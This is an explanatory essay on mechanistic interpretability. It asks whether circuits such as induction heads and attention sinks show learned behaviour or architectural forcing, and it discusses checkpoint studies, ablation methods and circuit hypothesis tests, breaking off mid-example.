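# Do circuits found in small models show that a behaviour is learned rather than forced by the architecture?

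## The inference from circuit to learning, and its rivals

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network as well as its outputs, and much of their work concerns circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, consisting of some of its components and the connections that carry information between them, which jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. Circuits are easiest to find in small networks of one or two layers, where a researcher can follow nearly every step.

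Researchers often describe the circuits they find as learned. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), for example, introduces the induction head, probably the best-known circuit component in language models, as "a mechanism learned by regular attention heads during standard training". The usual evidence is that the circuit is missing when training begins and present when it ends, and that disabling it weakens the behaviour. Whether this is good evidence that the behaviour was learned depends on the alternative explanation. The network's design might produce the behaviour whatever the training data contain. The random weights from which training starts might already hold the computation. Or any network of that design that can do the task might have to do it this way.

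### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. It first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and in many designs it adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The list at each position then passes through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running list the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Each layer's output therefore stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each token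 in the vocabulary.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one.

The layers come in two kinds. Feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) transform each position separately. Attention layers are the only ones that move information from one position to another, and each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three matrices of weights, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. It scores position j for position i by taking the dot product of i's query with j's key, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The head then averages the values in those proportions, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at i:

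attention weight a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d ]

output at i = W_O × Σ_j a(i, j) v(j)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Suppose a head can attend to four positions and their scores are 4, 0, 0 and 0. Softmax gives about 95% of the attention to the first and under 2% to each of the others. If all four scores are equal, each position gets 25%. The weights always sum to one, so a head always attends to at least one position.

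A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Without it, the network could copy the next token from its input during training instead of predicting it.

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two separable jobs. Its queries and keys determine where information comes from, and its values and output matrix determine what information the head moves and what effect that information has at its destination.

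All these matrices start out random. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, use a common method. They draw most weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, and use a smaller spread for the feed-forward layers. A single number, the seed, determines the draw. Training then adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce a loss, here the sum of −log p(next token given the earlier ones) over the training text. The loss has no term for heads or circuits. If the trained network contains a circuit, nobody put it there by hand, which is a large part of why people so readily call it learned.

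### The induction circuit

In the sequence A B X Y A, where the letters stand for any tokens, a sensible prediction for the next token is B, since B followed A last time. The standard circuit makes this prediction with two heads in different layers.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, regardless of which tokens are there. At position 2 it attends to A and copies A into the stream. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) reports that this copy has a different code from A's ordinary embedding. Position 2 therefore holds both its own token, B, and the preceding token, A, in forms that later layers can distinguish. The same head tags position 3 as "preceded by B", position 4 as "preceded by X", and so on.

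In the second layer, the induction head works at position 5, where the current token is A. Its query matrix turns "the token here is A" into a search for the tag "preceded by A". Its key matrix extracts the tags and little of the tokens' own identities. Only position 2 carries the matching tag, so it gets most of the attention. The value and output matrices then copy the identity of the token there, B, which raises the logit for B.

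Because the keys are shifted, a search for A lands one step to the right of A, where the useful token is. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the second head builds its keys from the first head's output. They observed that when an induction head finds no match, it attends to the first token and does nothing. The first token is then an example of an attention sink, a position that receives much attention whatever its content.

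*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* explains why the mechanism needs two layers. B and the second A start with no information in common. The key at position 2 can reflect B and perhaps its position, so a query built from A has nothing to match there until an earlier head has copied information about the first A to that position. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) reports, citing a proof by Sanford and colleagues, that one standard attention layer cannot implement the mechanism. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no feed-forward layers, are enough. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their trained two-layer models and none in their one-layer models, which is consistent with both results.

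The rule applies whatever tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times, which looks nothing like ordinary text, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (or of recent ones) and raises the logits of the tokens it attends to.

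That definition specifies what a head does but not how. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic, in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. An early head attends from the second A back to the first A and copies its position. A later head moves that position forward by one and attends there. The model still predicts B, but no position gets a "preceded by A" tag. This mechanism needs positional information in the residual stream, which only some designs supply.

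### The argument

Put as a philosopher might put it, the inference from circuit to learning runs:

1. Before training, the network has neither the circuit nor the behaviour. After training it has both.
2. If we ablate the circuit in the trained network, the behaviour goes away.
3. Therefore the network learned the behaviour.

Papers rarely set out the inference this way. Olsson and colleagues tracked induction heads through training and also knocked them out, but they used the results to support a different claim, that induction heads cause most in-context learning. By in-context learning they mean a model's better prediction of later tokens than of earlier ones. Barez and colleagues also cite ablation and abrupt emergence as support for the account of the mechanism. Papers tend to call the behaviour "learned" in passing, as though the same evidence showed that too.

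For induction heads in small models, both premises look sound. Direct measurements of the weights support premise 1. A head that copies needs a value-and-output matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues (roughly, groups of tokens that raise their own probability when the head attends to them). Elhage and colleagues found that their randomly initialised matrices, like ordinary random matrices, had positive and negative eigenvalues in equal measure, while the eigenvalues of the induction heads in their trained two-layer model were strongly skewed towards positive values. For premise 2, Olsson and colleagues concluded from ablations that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models comes from these heads.

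The conclusion still does not follow. A child's adult teeth are absent at birth and come in during the school years, and a child who loses them all can no longer chew an apple. Both premises are true of the teeth, but growth explains them better than learning does. Olsson and colleagues compare their method to that of a neuroscientist who watches a brain develop and studies patients with injuries. The comparison is apt, but the inference has the same gap there, since much of what appears in a developing brain, and breaks when injured, depends little on instruction.

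The argument lacks a claim about what would have happened with different training data. In a weak sense, "learned" means only that the behaviour arose during training. Premise 1 establishes this by itself, and ablation adds nothing. In the stronger and more interesting sense, the behaviour arose because of what was in the training data. Ablation cannot establish this, because it compares a trained network with a damaged copy of itself, and both come from the same data. Watching a single training run cannot establish it either.

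### The rivals, defined

Train(A, s, D) is the network that results from training architecture A from seed s on data D. Here A covers everything in the set-up except the seed and the data: the layers, heads, mask, treatment of position, distribution of starting weights and training procedure. The score b measures the behaviour. For induction, b could be the extra log-probability that a network gives to the correct token the second time a random sequence appears. For a mechanism, b could be 1 if the mechanism is present and 0 if not. The hypotheses differ in which of A, s and D we vary and which we hold fixed.

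| Hypothesis | Held fixed | Varied | What it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-dependent (learned) | A, including the distribution of starting weights | D | For some pair of datasets D and D′, b(Train(A, s, D)) is high for most seeds and b(Train(A, s, D′)) is low for most seeds |
| Unconditionally forced | A | All the weights, trained or not | b is high for almost every setting of the weights |
| Conditionally forced | A and the task | The weights, among settings that solve the task | b is high for every such setting |
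| Latent at initialisation | A and the random weights that s supplies | Only the encoding of inputs and outputs, or which weights to delete | For most seeds, some encoding or deletion makes b high |
| Seed-dependent | A and D | s | b is high for some seeds and low for others |

The causal mask is an example of unconditional forcing. The first position in a sequence can attend only to itself, so every head's attention weight there is exactly 1, whatever the model's parameters or the data. Induction is not forced in this way, since a transformer with random parameters will almost surely fail the repeated-sequence test. Evidence against unconditional forcing of induction heads therefore refutes a view that hardly anyone holds, but for attention sinks such forcing is a serious possibility.

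Latency, the possibility that the behaviour is already present in the untrained network, is easier to miss. Zhong and Andreas distinguish two explanations of why transformers do well at certain tasks. In the first, the untrained network computes nothing useful, but its architecture makes the behaviour easy to learn. In the second, the untrained network already implements the behaviour in some form, and training only has to find a way to access it. They compare two minimisation problems to tell these explanations apart. Let E be the weights that encode the inputs, U the weights that decode the outputs, and F everything in between. Full training minimises the loss over E, F and U, while embedding-only training minimises the same loss over E and U and leaves F at its random initial values. If embedding-only training succeeds, F could already perform the behaviour before training, given a suitable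 encoding of the inputs and decoding of the outputs.

The explanation from ease of training describes an inductive bias, which leads this architecture and training procedure to one solution more readily than to others that would fit the data equally well. This is compatible with the solution being learned from data.

Whether a result depends on the seed can depend on the choice of b. In a transformer with three layers and one head in each, an induction circuit can occupy layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, found in a simplified attention-only model that the starting weights determine which of the three forms. All three score the same if b measures whether the network completes the pattern, but the score depends on the seed if b measures whether the circuit is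 in layers 1 and 3. Two people who disagree about whether the circuit depends on the seed may therefore both be right about the same set of networks, because they are using different definitions of b.

### Learned and forced at once

The question "learned or forced?" need not have one answer, because one mechanism can both depend on the data and be forced under certain conditions.

Olsson and colleagues remark that there does not seem to be any other mechanism that could drive in-context learning in the two-layer attention-only transformer that the earlier paper analysed. This observation concerns one model, but suppose someone proved that every setting of this architecture's weights that completes repeated random sequences contains a previous-token head feeding an induction head. The mechanism would then be conditionally forced. If the same architecture were trained on sequences in which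 no token occurs twice, completing repeated patterns would not reduce the loss, so one would not expect to find the circuit. The mechanism would therefore be data-dependent as well, since the data would determine whether the network learns the task and the architecture would determine how it does so.

Latency is also compatible with learning, since a network might need data to find the encodings that expose a computation already present in its random weights. But data-dependence conflicts with the claim that the architecture forces a behaviour unconditionally. If nearly all weight settings produce the behaviour, changing the dataset cannot remove it unless training moves the weights into the small set of exceptions.

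Conditional forcing is also relative to the architecture and to how finely one describes the mechanism. When Olsson and colleagues altered attention so that each key could blend in the key of the preceding token, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lack, so the need for two layers comes from standard attention, not from the task. The level of description matters because "a previous-token head supplies the keys of an induction head" cannot be forced in designs where pointer arithmetic is also available, while "one attention step depends on the result of an earlier one" covers both routes and is more likely to be forced. Anyone who claims that a mechanism had to be there needs to specify both the architecture and the description, since a loose enough description makes the claim easy to make and not very informative.

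### What it takes for evidence to favour one hypothesis

Evidence E favours hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 only if E is more probable given H1 than given H2. The ratio P(E | H1) / P(E | H2) measures how strongly E favours H1. If the ratio is 1, E does not help us choose between them, however striking it is.

Olsson and colleagues make a similar argument. They find that induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same narrow window of training across many models, and judge this very improbable unless something connects the two. But they acknowledge that they had only about 15 snapshots of the large models over the course of training, which makes a coincidence less surprising. They add that a shared cause, such as the network starting to combine its layers, would also produce the same timing.

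Apply the rule to emergence, with numbers invented for the purpose. Call a behaviour freely learned if it is data-dependent and not conditionally forced, so that the network could have solved the task some other way. Let E be the finding that the behaviour is absent at the first checkpoint and present at the last. Suppose that:

- P(E | freely learned) = 0.95
- P(E | conditionally forced) = 0.95
- P(E | unconditionally forced) = 0.02

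The last number is low because a behaviour that almost every setting of the weights produces should be visible before training; the 2% allows for a scoring error or an unusual draw of random weights. The middle number is high because a random network does not solve the task, so a mechanism that every network needs to solve it can be missing until the network does.

Emergence then favours free learning over unconditional forcing by 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5 to 1. It does not favour free learning over conditional forcing, because that ratio is 0.95 / 0.95, or 1. Someone who began with a third of their confidence in each hypothesis would end with about 49.5% in free learning, 49.5% in conditional forcing and 1% in unconditional forcing. A second independent run with the same outcome would raise the first ratio above 2,000 but leave the second at 1, so repeating the result would not help distinguish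 free learning from conditional forcing. Emergence is also about as likely under latency as under free learning, since a network whose input and output codes are still random would fail the test at the start and pass it later.

Ablation also fails to show that a mechanism was learned rather than forced. Replacing a head's output with zero has the same effect as setting its output matrix to zero, which is just another setting of the same architecture's weights. Under conditional forcing, every setting that solves the task must contain the mechanism, so a network stripped of every copy cannot solve the task. If the mechanism was freely learned, the network might still solve the task by another route. A clean ablation result is therefore, if anything, slightly more probable under conditional forcing.

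To tell free learning from conditional forcing, we need only one secure example of a network that has the same architecture and solves the task without the mechanism, which conditional forcing rules out. Musat and colleagues' three-layer models are a counterexample to any claim that the circuit must occupy one particular pair of layers. The pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, if Olsson and colleagues have read it correctly, is a counterexample to the claim that a transformer with positions in its residual stream must use a previous-token head.

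## Watching a circuit appear across training checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one point in training. Researchers can run the same test on a series of checkpoints and plot the score against the amount of text the network had been trained on. When most people say that a network learned a circuit, they have in mind a curve that starts flat and then climbs. The best-known curves of this kind come from work on induction heads.

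### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers, each through a single training run. The small models had one to six layers and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, they took the loss at the 500th token of a text, subtracted the loss at the 50th, and averaged over many texts. A negative score means later tokens are easier to predict. The loss uses natural logarithms, so the score is in nats. A gap of 0.4 nats means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

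In models with more than one layer, the gap started below 0.15 nats, widened to about 0.4 nats in a narrow window of training, from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (1 to 3 billion in the small models), and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same window, when some heads' scores on the test with repeated random tokens rose abruptly. One-layer models showed neither change.

In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at finishing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared before. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley" both times until then. This decline would be expected if the models had begun to copy whatever followed a word last time, but not if they had merely improved at English.

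The small models show most clearly how abrupt the change was. Olsson and colleagues saved them about every 50 million tokens, so about 40 checkpoints fall inside the window. They saved the large models only each time the number of training steps doubled, so just one or two of those checkpoints fall inside it.

The shared timing across 34 models is weaker evidence than it might seem, partly because models trained on the same dataset also read it in the same order. Olsson and colleagues judged that no scheduled change in the training settings explains the window, but in the small models the learning rate (the size of each training step) rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window. They also saw the same change in some small models trained only on books. This makes it less likely that one particular text order caused the change, but it doesn't rule out the learning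 rate schedule.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar sequence in a small transformer trained to choose the right label. The network first learned to guess between the two labels in its context, ignoring the other three. Then the loss fell suddenly to nearly zero as induction circuits formed. Before that, first-layer heads were reducing the loss in some other way, perhaps by using simple associations between tokens, but by the end they contributed almost nothing directly. So a network that lacks a circuit at an early checkpoint may still have some other means of doing the task.

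### Stable algorithms, changing heads

Many trajectory studies stop soon after a circuit forms. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for much longer, through 300 billion tokens of training. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints each, the first saved before any training. They tested behaviour in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those up to 2.8 billion.

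The four tasks were simple. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should prefer "Mary" to "John". Given a war that began in 1732, it should complete the end date with a later year. The other two tasks were choosing a pronoun that fits a name and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much the model's performance would change if a given connection carried the value from a misleading version of the input. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

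The timing was similar across most model sizes. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, which agrees with the findings of Olsson and colleagues. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence in the John and Mary task, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

Individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. A head in layer 5 that raised the probability of the next item in a series, such as the number after 11, weakened towards the end of training while another in layer 11 grew stronger. The model's performance did not drop during these changes.

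The algorithm for the John and Mary task changed much less. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, a second group uses this to steer attention away from John, and the name movers then copy "Mary". Tigges and colleagues measured the share of the relevant effect that passed through each step. These shares were generally above 50% and stayed steady in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

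The researchers had worked out the algorithm from the 160-million-parameter model at the end of training, and they tested for it only at checkpoints where all its component types were already present. The result therefore shows that the network kept using the algorithm once it had formed, but tells us little about what the network did before then. The researchers also caution that the results might differ on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, and that Pythia is only one family of models.

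Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found more turnover in the induction circuit itself. Xu studied Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters. The first two are dense, meaning every token uses all the weights. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Xu tested each model at about ten checkpoints (the paper's text gives ten, but its list has eight or nine) on 2,000 synthetic sequences that contain A B and later A again. A head counted as part of the induction circuit if it gave B at least 50 times the average attention it gave other positions.

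Xu compared the heads that passed at the end with those that passed at the first checkpoint where any did. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

These numbers are similar, but the circuits changed in different ways. OLMo's circuit began with one head and ended with three, so its overlap is 1/3 even though the original head remained. In OLMoE, the ratios of the two strongest heads at formation fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1, while another head's ratio rose from 25 to 165.

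A head that no longer passes the screen can still contribute to induction. Xu found that heads which had turned into attention sinks no longer mattered for it. Removing Pythia's three former induction heads barely changed accuracy on the synthetic task. One of OLMoE's two former induction heads had instead begun to attend from each token to its previous occurrence, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. That is a large drop from a baseline of only 4 or 5%, but such a low baseline also makes the measurement noisy, so Xu compared it with removing random heads from the same layer. Only OLMoE had heads that changed in this second way, and each of the three models comes from a single seed.

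### Layers that never acquire a sink

In the same study, Xu counted a head as a sink head if attention to the first token was its strongest pattern and at least 30 times its average attention elsewhere. The share of sink heads rose during training to 58% in Pythia and over 75% in the other two models. This fits earlier findings. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks appear only after effective optimisation on enough data, and *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a sharp rise in the middle and late layers of a 410-million-parameter model of the Pythia design.

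But the first two layers (0 and 1) had no sink heads at any checkpoint in any of the three models. Xu concludes that "this is an architectural floor, not a learned outcome." The counts for two of the models follow.

| Model and training so far | Layers 0 and 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 2 million tokens | 0 of 16 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Pythia 1B, 300 billion (end) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
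| OLMo 1B, 117 billion | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| OLMo 1B, 264 billion | 0 of 32 | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| OLMo 1B, 3,048 billion (end) | 0 of 32 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Layers 0 and 1 might be unable to form sinks, or training might never have favoured sinks there. The absence of sinks in these layers fits both explanations, but only the first would mean that the architecture prevents them. Xu does not separate the two, writing that a sink is not something the model "can or wants to do" so early in the network.

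The other layers show that a run of zeros is weak evidence that a layer cannot form sink heads. Pythia's layers 2 and 3 also stayed at zero throughout training, but the same layers in OLMo acquired sink heads. OLMoE's layer 2 acquired its first after about 2,500 billion tokens, nearly halfway through training. If its developers had stopped at 2,000 billion, sink heads would have seemed unable to form in OLMoE's first three layers.

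There is also direct evidence against the floor as a general fact about transformers. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what share of heads in Meta's Llama models give more than 30% of their attention to the first position. They published averages over all layers, over all but the first, and so on, so we can calculate the values for individual layers. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, layer 0 comes to 16 × 90.32 − 15 × 92.07, or about 64% of heads, and the same calculation gives nearly 100% for layer 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are about 37% and 99%.

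Those figures hold when the text begins with Llama's special start token. When Peng and colleagues removed it, the figures for both layers fell to about zero, while those for the later layers hardly changed. Xu's test sequences were made of random tokens, so they probably also began with an ordinary token.

Peng and colleagues propose a mechanism that would explain the difference. A start token has its own embedding, so heads in layer 0 can detect it immediately. An ordinary token has the same embedding in first position as anywhere else, but the causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore not averaged with other positions and tends to be larger. Feed-forward layers amplify this difference, and after two layers the first position carries a signal that later heads can detect.

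Llama-2-7B fits this account. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that the model's first two layers attend mostly to recent tokens, while its later layers attend mostly to the first token. They also noted that this first token was mostly random during training because of how the developers split the text. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that the sink in that model similarly depends on how the first feed-forward layer transforms the positional encoding.

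The architecture therefore matters, because marking the first position without a start token takes some computation. But changing a single input token can remove Llama's early sinks, even with the architecture and all the weights fixed. A series of checkpoints can't show that a floor is architectural even for ordinary first tokens. That would require a proof, like those that exist for some claims about sinks, or at least a determined but failed attempt to train a sink into layer 0.

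### Picking the best head and looking backwards

A common way to draw a trajectory is to pick the head that scores highest at the last checkpoint and plot its earlier scores. This produces a rising curve even when no circuit has formed.

Pythia 1B has 128 heads. Suppose none of them does anything of interest, and each head's score at each checkpoint is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 128 such draws is about 2.6 on average. If we pick the head with the highest score at the last checkpoint, its expected score there is about 2.6, but its expected score at every earlier checkpoint is 0 because we did not use those scores to choose it. A plot of its expected score would therefore be flat until the last checkpoint, where it would jump.

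Real scores are correlated from one checkpoint to the next, which makes the false curve more convincing. If the correlation is 0.7 between neighbouring checkpoints and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the chosen head's expected scores at the last five checkpoints are 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8 and 2.6, which looks like a learning curve.

The strongest induction head in Pythia ends training with a ratio above 180, far higher than noise usually produces. When Xu pointed the induction screen at random positions instead of the right one, 99% of the ratios were below about 2. But the rare exceptions were very large. At three of the five checkpoints tested this way, the highest false ratio exceeded the highest real one, and one false ratio reached 768. Xu attributes these exceptions to heads that concentrate on a single position, which the random draw happened to hit. Because such extreme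 ratios occur, the calculation that assumes normal noise may understate the risk of mistaking noise for an induction head.

Tracing only the final induction heads back through training also misses the heads that dropped out. Xu found that two-thirds of the final heads had already passed the screen within the first 0.3 to 2% of training, which suggests that the circuit forms early and remains stable. Screening every head at every checkpoint, however, revealed strong early heads that later lost the pattern.

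This second procedure is the better remedy for the false rise. In the noise example, the best head at each checkpoint scores about 2.6, so the curve is flat. Olsson and colleagues avoided the problem in much the same way by plotting every head, and their in-context learning score does not require choosing heads.

Independent screening tends to exaggerate turnover. If the scores were pure noise, different heads would be selected at nearly every checkpoint, and the circuits would barely overlap. Noise also moves heads near the threshold in and out of the circuit. Xu repeated the comparison with thresholds from 30 to 100 and got overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5, so the exact figure of a third deserves little weight. But a fall from 165 to 3 would show up at any reasonable threshold.

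Researchers can also choose the heads on half of the test sequences and plot their scores on the other half. This removes the effect of chance in the sequences, but not in the weights. A head that has drifted into a pattern by chance by the last checkpoint will show it on any sequences, and choosing the head for that reason still makes its scores seem to climb across the earlier checkpoints. Screening each checkpoint separately deals with both kinds of chance, so it is preferable when the checkpoints are available.

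### When a threshold makes change look sudden

In OLMo 1B, the share of sink heads rose from 7.4% at one checkpoint to 70.3% at the next. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but the change may have been more gradual. The two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia 1B's training data, and the share counts only heads that have passed a threshold.

If the heads' scores, on some suitable scale, form a bell curve that moves steadily upwards, few heads cross the line while only the upper tail has reached it, and many cross as the middle of the curve goes past. When 7.4% of heads are above the line, the centre of the curve is about 1.4 standard deviations below it. When 70.3% are, the centre is about 0.5 above. So the typical head moved about 2 standard deviations between those checkpoints. Over the previous interval, in which the amount of text also grew a little over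 twofold, the share went from 0 to 7.4%, and on the same assumptions the typical head probably moved more than 1 standard deviation. The second step is therefore nearly nine times as large as the first when measured by the share of heads above the line, but at most about twice as large when measured by how far the typical head moved. The true distribution may not be a bell curve, and Xu grants that finer checkpoints could show a sharper or smoother transition.

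The choice of threshold also affects when a circuit seems to form. The strongest induction head in Pythia 1B passed the 50-fold threshold at the checkpoint after 6.3 billion tokens. Xu also tracked how many independent directions the head's output varied in across the test sequences. That number rose from under 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, so the head was changing long before it passed the threshold.

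This objection applies less to the abrupt change Olsson and colleagues found in small models, because they plotted continuous scores at closely spaced checkpoints. Even there, a sudden change would not be evidence that the behaviour was learned rather than forced by the architecture. If a task needs two heads to work together, neither helps much until the other is in place, so performance may jump whether or not another mechanism could have performed the task.

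### Which rivals a trajectory excludes

Checkpoints that start from random weights can show that the architecture does not force a behaviour whatever the weights, and they show this for induction. At Pythia 1B's first checkpoint in Xu's study, after about 2 million tokens, the weights were still essentially random, and no head passed the induction screen or the sink screen.

Watching a circuit appear requires a checkpoint from before it formed. OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens of training and already contains induction heads, so its public checkpoints alone cannot refute even the claim that every such network has induction heads from the start.

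The refutation also applies only to the behaviour as measured. An untrained network with nearly uniform attention already sends more total attention to the first position than to any other, because every position can attend to it. This counts as a sink if sinks are defined by total attention received, but not if the definition requires a ratio of 30.

Conditional forcing remains possible. The turnover of heads shows that no particular head is indispensable, but some head may still have to do the same job. The algorithm that Tigges and colleagues found was stable, but we would expect that even if the task allowed many others, because a network that already performs a task well is under little pressure to change its method.

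These studies also do little to isolate the effect of the data. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes acquire abilities at similar times because they learn the most common tasks first. That would make the timing depend on the data, but all the Pythia models were trained on the same dataset. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B were trained on different text and formed their induction circuits at different times, but they also differ in design.

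A training trajectory also cannot rule out that the computation was latent at initialisation. Testing more frequent checkpoints would not help, because each test covers the middle layers together with the network's current input and output encodings, which are random at the start of training.

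## Ablation after training and intervention during training

Checkpoints can show when a circuit appears, but a circuit could appear and do nothing useful. To find out whether a network relies on one, researchers ablate it by replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, then measure how much worse the network performs. This shows what the finished network uses, but not where the circuit came from.

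### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose a head outputs 9, 10 or 11 depending on the input, and a later layer subtracts 10, leaving −1, 0 or 1. Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0, so the subtraction gives −10, a value that never occurred in training. If the network then fails, the cause might be the lost information or the unusual value. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many inputs, here 10. The subtraction then gives 0, which is a normal value but no longer varies with the input. Resampling ablation uses the head's output on another input. Such values occur in normal operation, but they describe the wrong input and can add misleading information.

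Dahiya and Blondin (2026) faced this last problem in *Copying Before Suppression*, which studies how Pythia models do the John and Mary task, where the right answer is "Mary". If a head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt about Alice, the model may favour John less only because Alice is now also a candidate answer. For their main test of heads that copy names, they therefore replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts with different names.

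The choice of replacement values can change the size of an effect. An early checkpoint of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model chose correctly between the two names 30% of the time. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of its early feed-forward layers with outputs from matching prompts that had no repeated name, accuracy rose to 60%. When they used the mean output instead, accuracy rose to 47%.

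### Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

A circuit is necessary if the network fails when researchers ablate only the circuit. It is sufficient if the network still succeeds when they ablate everything else. It is minimal if removing any part of it makes the network perform worse.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned strict versions of these ideas into statistical tests:

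- Equivalence tests sufficiency. The circuit alone and the full network should each outperform the other on about half the examples, give or take 10 percentage points.
- Independence tests necessity. Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the performance of the full network.
- For minimality, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from them. Removing a real connection should nearly always matter more than removing one of these.

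They applied the tests to six published circuits. Four came from trained transformers: the induction circuit, the circuit for the John and Mary task, one for completing the end date of a war (the greater-than task), and one that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The other two came from untrained transformers, whose weights were compiled from written programs by a tool called Tracr. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are "x".

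| Circuit | Source of the weights | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of "x" | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Trained | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Trained | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| John and Mary | Trained | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Trained | Fail | Fail | Fail |

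Only the circuits in the two compiled networks passed every test, and those circuits were not learned. Treating a clean ablation result as a sign of learning would therefore misclassify the circuits in both networks as learned. It would also cast the most doubt on the John and Mary circuit and the greater-than circuit, which did arise in training.

Compiled networks, whose weights are constructed rather than trained, show that the tests depend on a network's weights and not on how it got them. Free learning, conditional forcing and latency at initialisation are different accounts of how a network got its weights. All three could produce the same weights, in which case the tests could not distinguish them.

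The passes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test fails to detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one. The published circuits still have some value despite the failures. The induction and Python circuits reproduced the network's behaviour better than random circuits containing 30% of the network's connections, and the other two trained circuits beat random ones containing 90%. But about half of the greater-than circuit's connections could be removed without making it less faithful.

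One result suggests particular caution in claiming that a circuit is necessary. On the John and Mary task and the greater-than task, ablating the entire network did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement values came from an altered prompt. The effect disappeared when the values were set to zero instead. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

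### Two pathways that do the same job

Even with perfect measurements, ablation can leave several explanations standing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a network small enough to work through by hand. The input X is 0 or 1, and it equals 1 with probability p. Two internal components copy it, so A = X and B = X. The output Y is 1 if either A or B is 1:

Y = A or B

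So Y always equals X. If we ablate A by setting it to 0, B still carries the input and Y doesn't change. The same holds if we ablate B. Someone who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, but setting both to 0 makes Y always 0.

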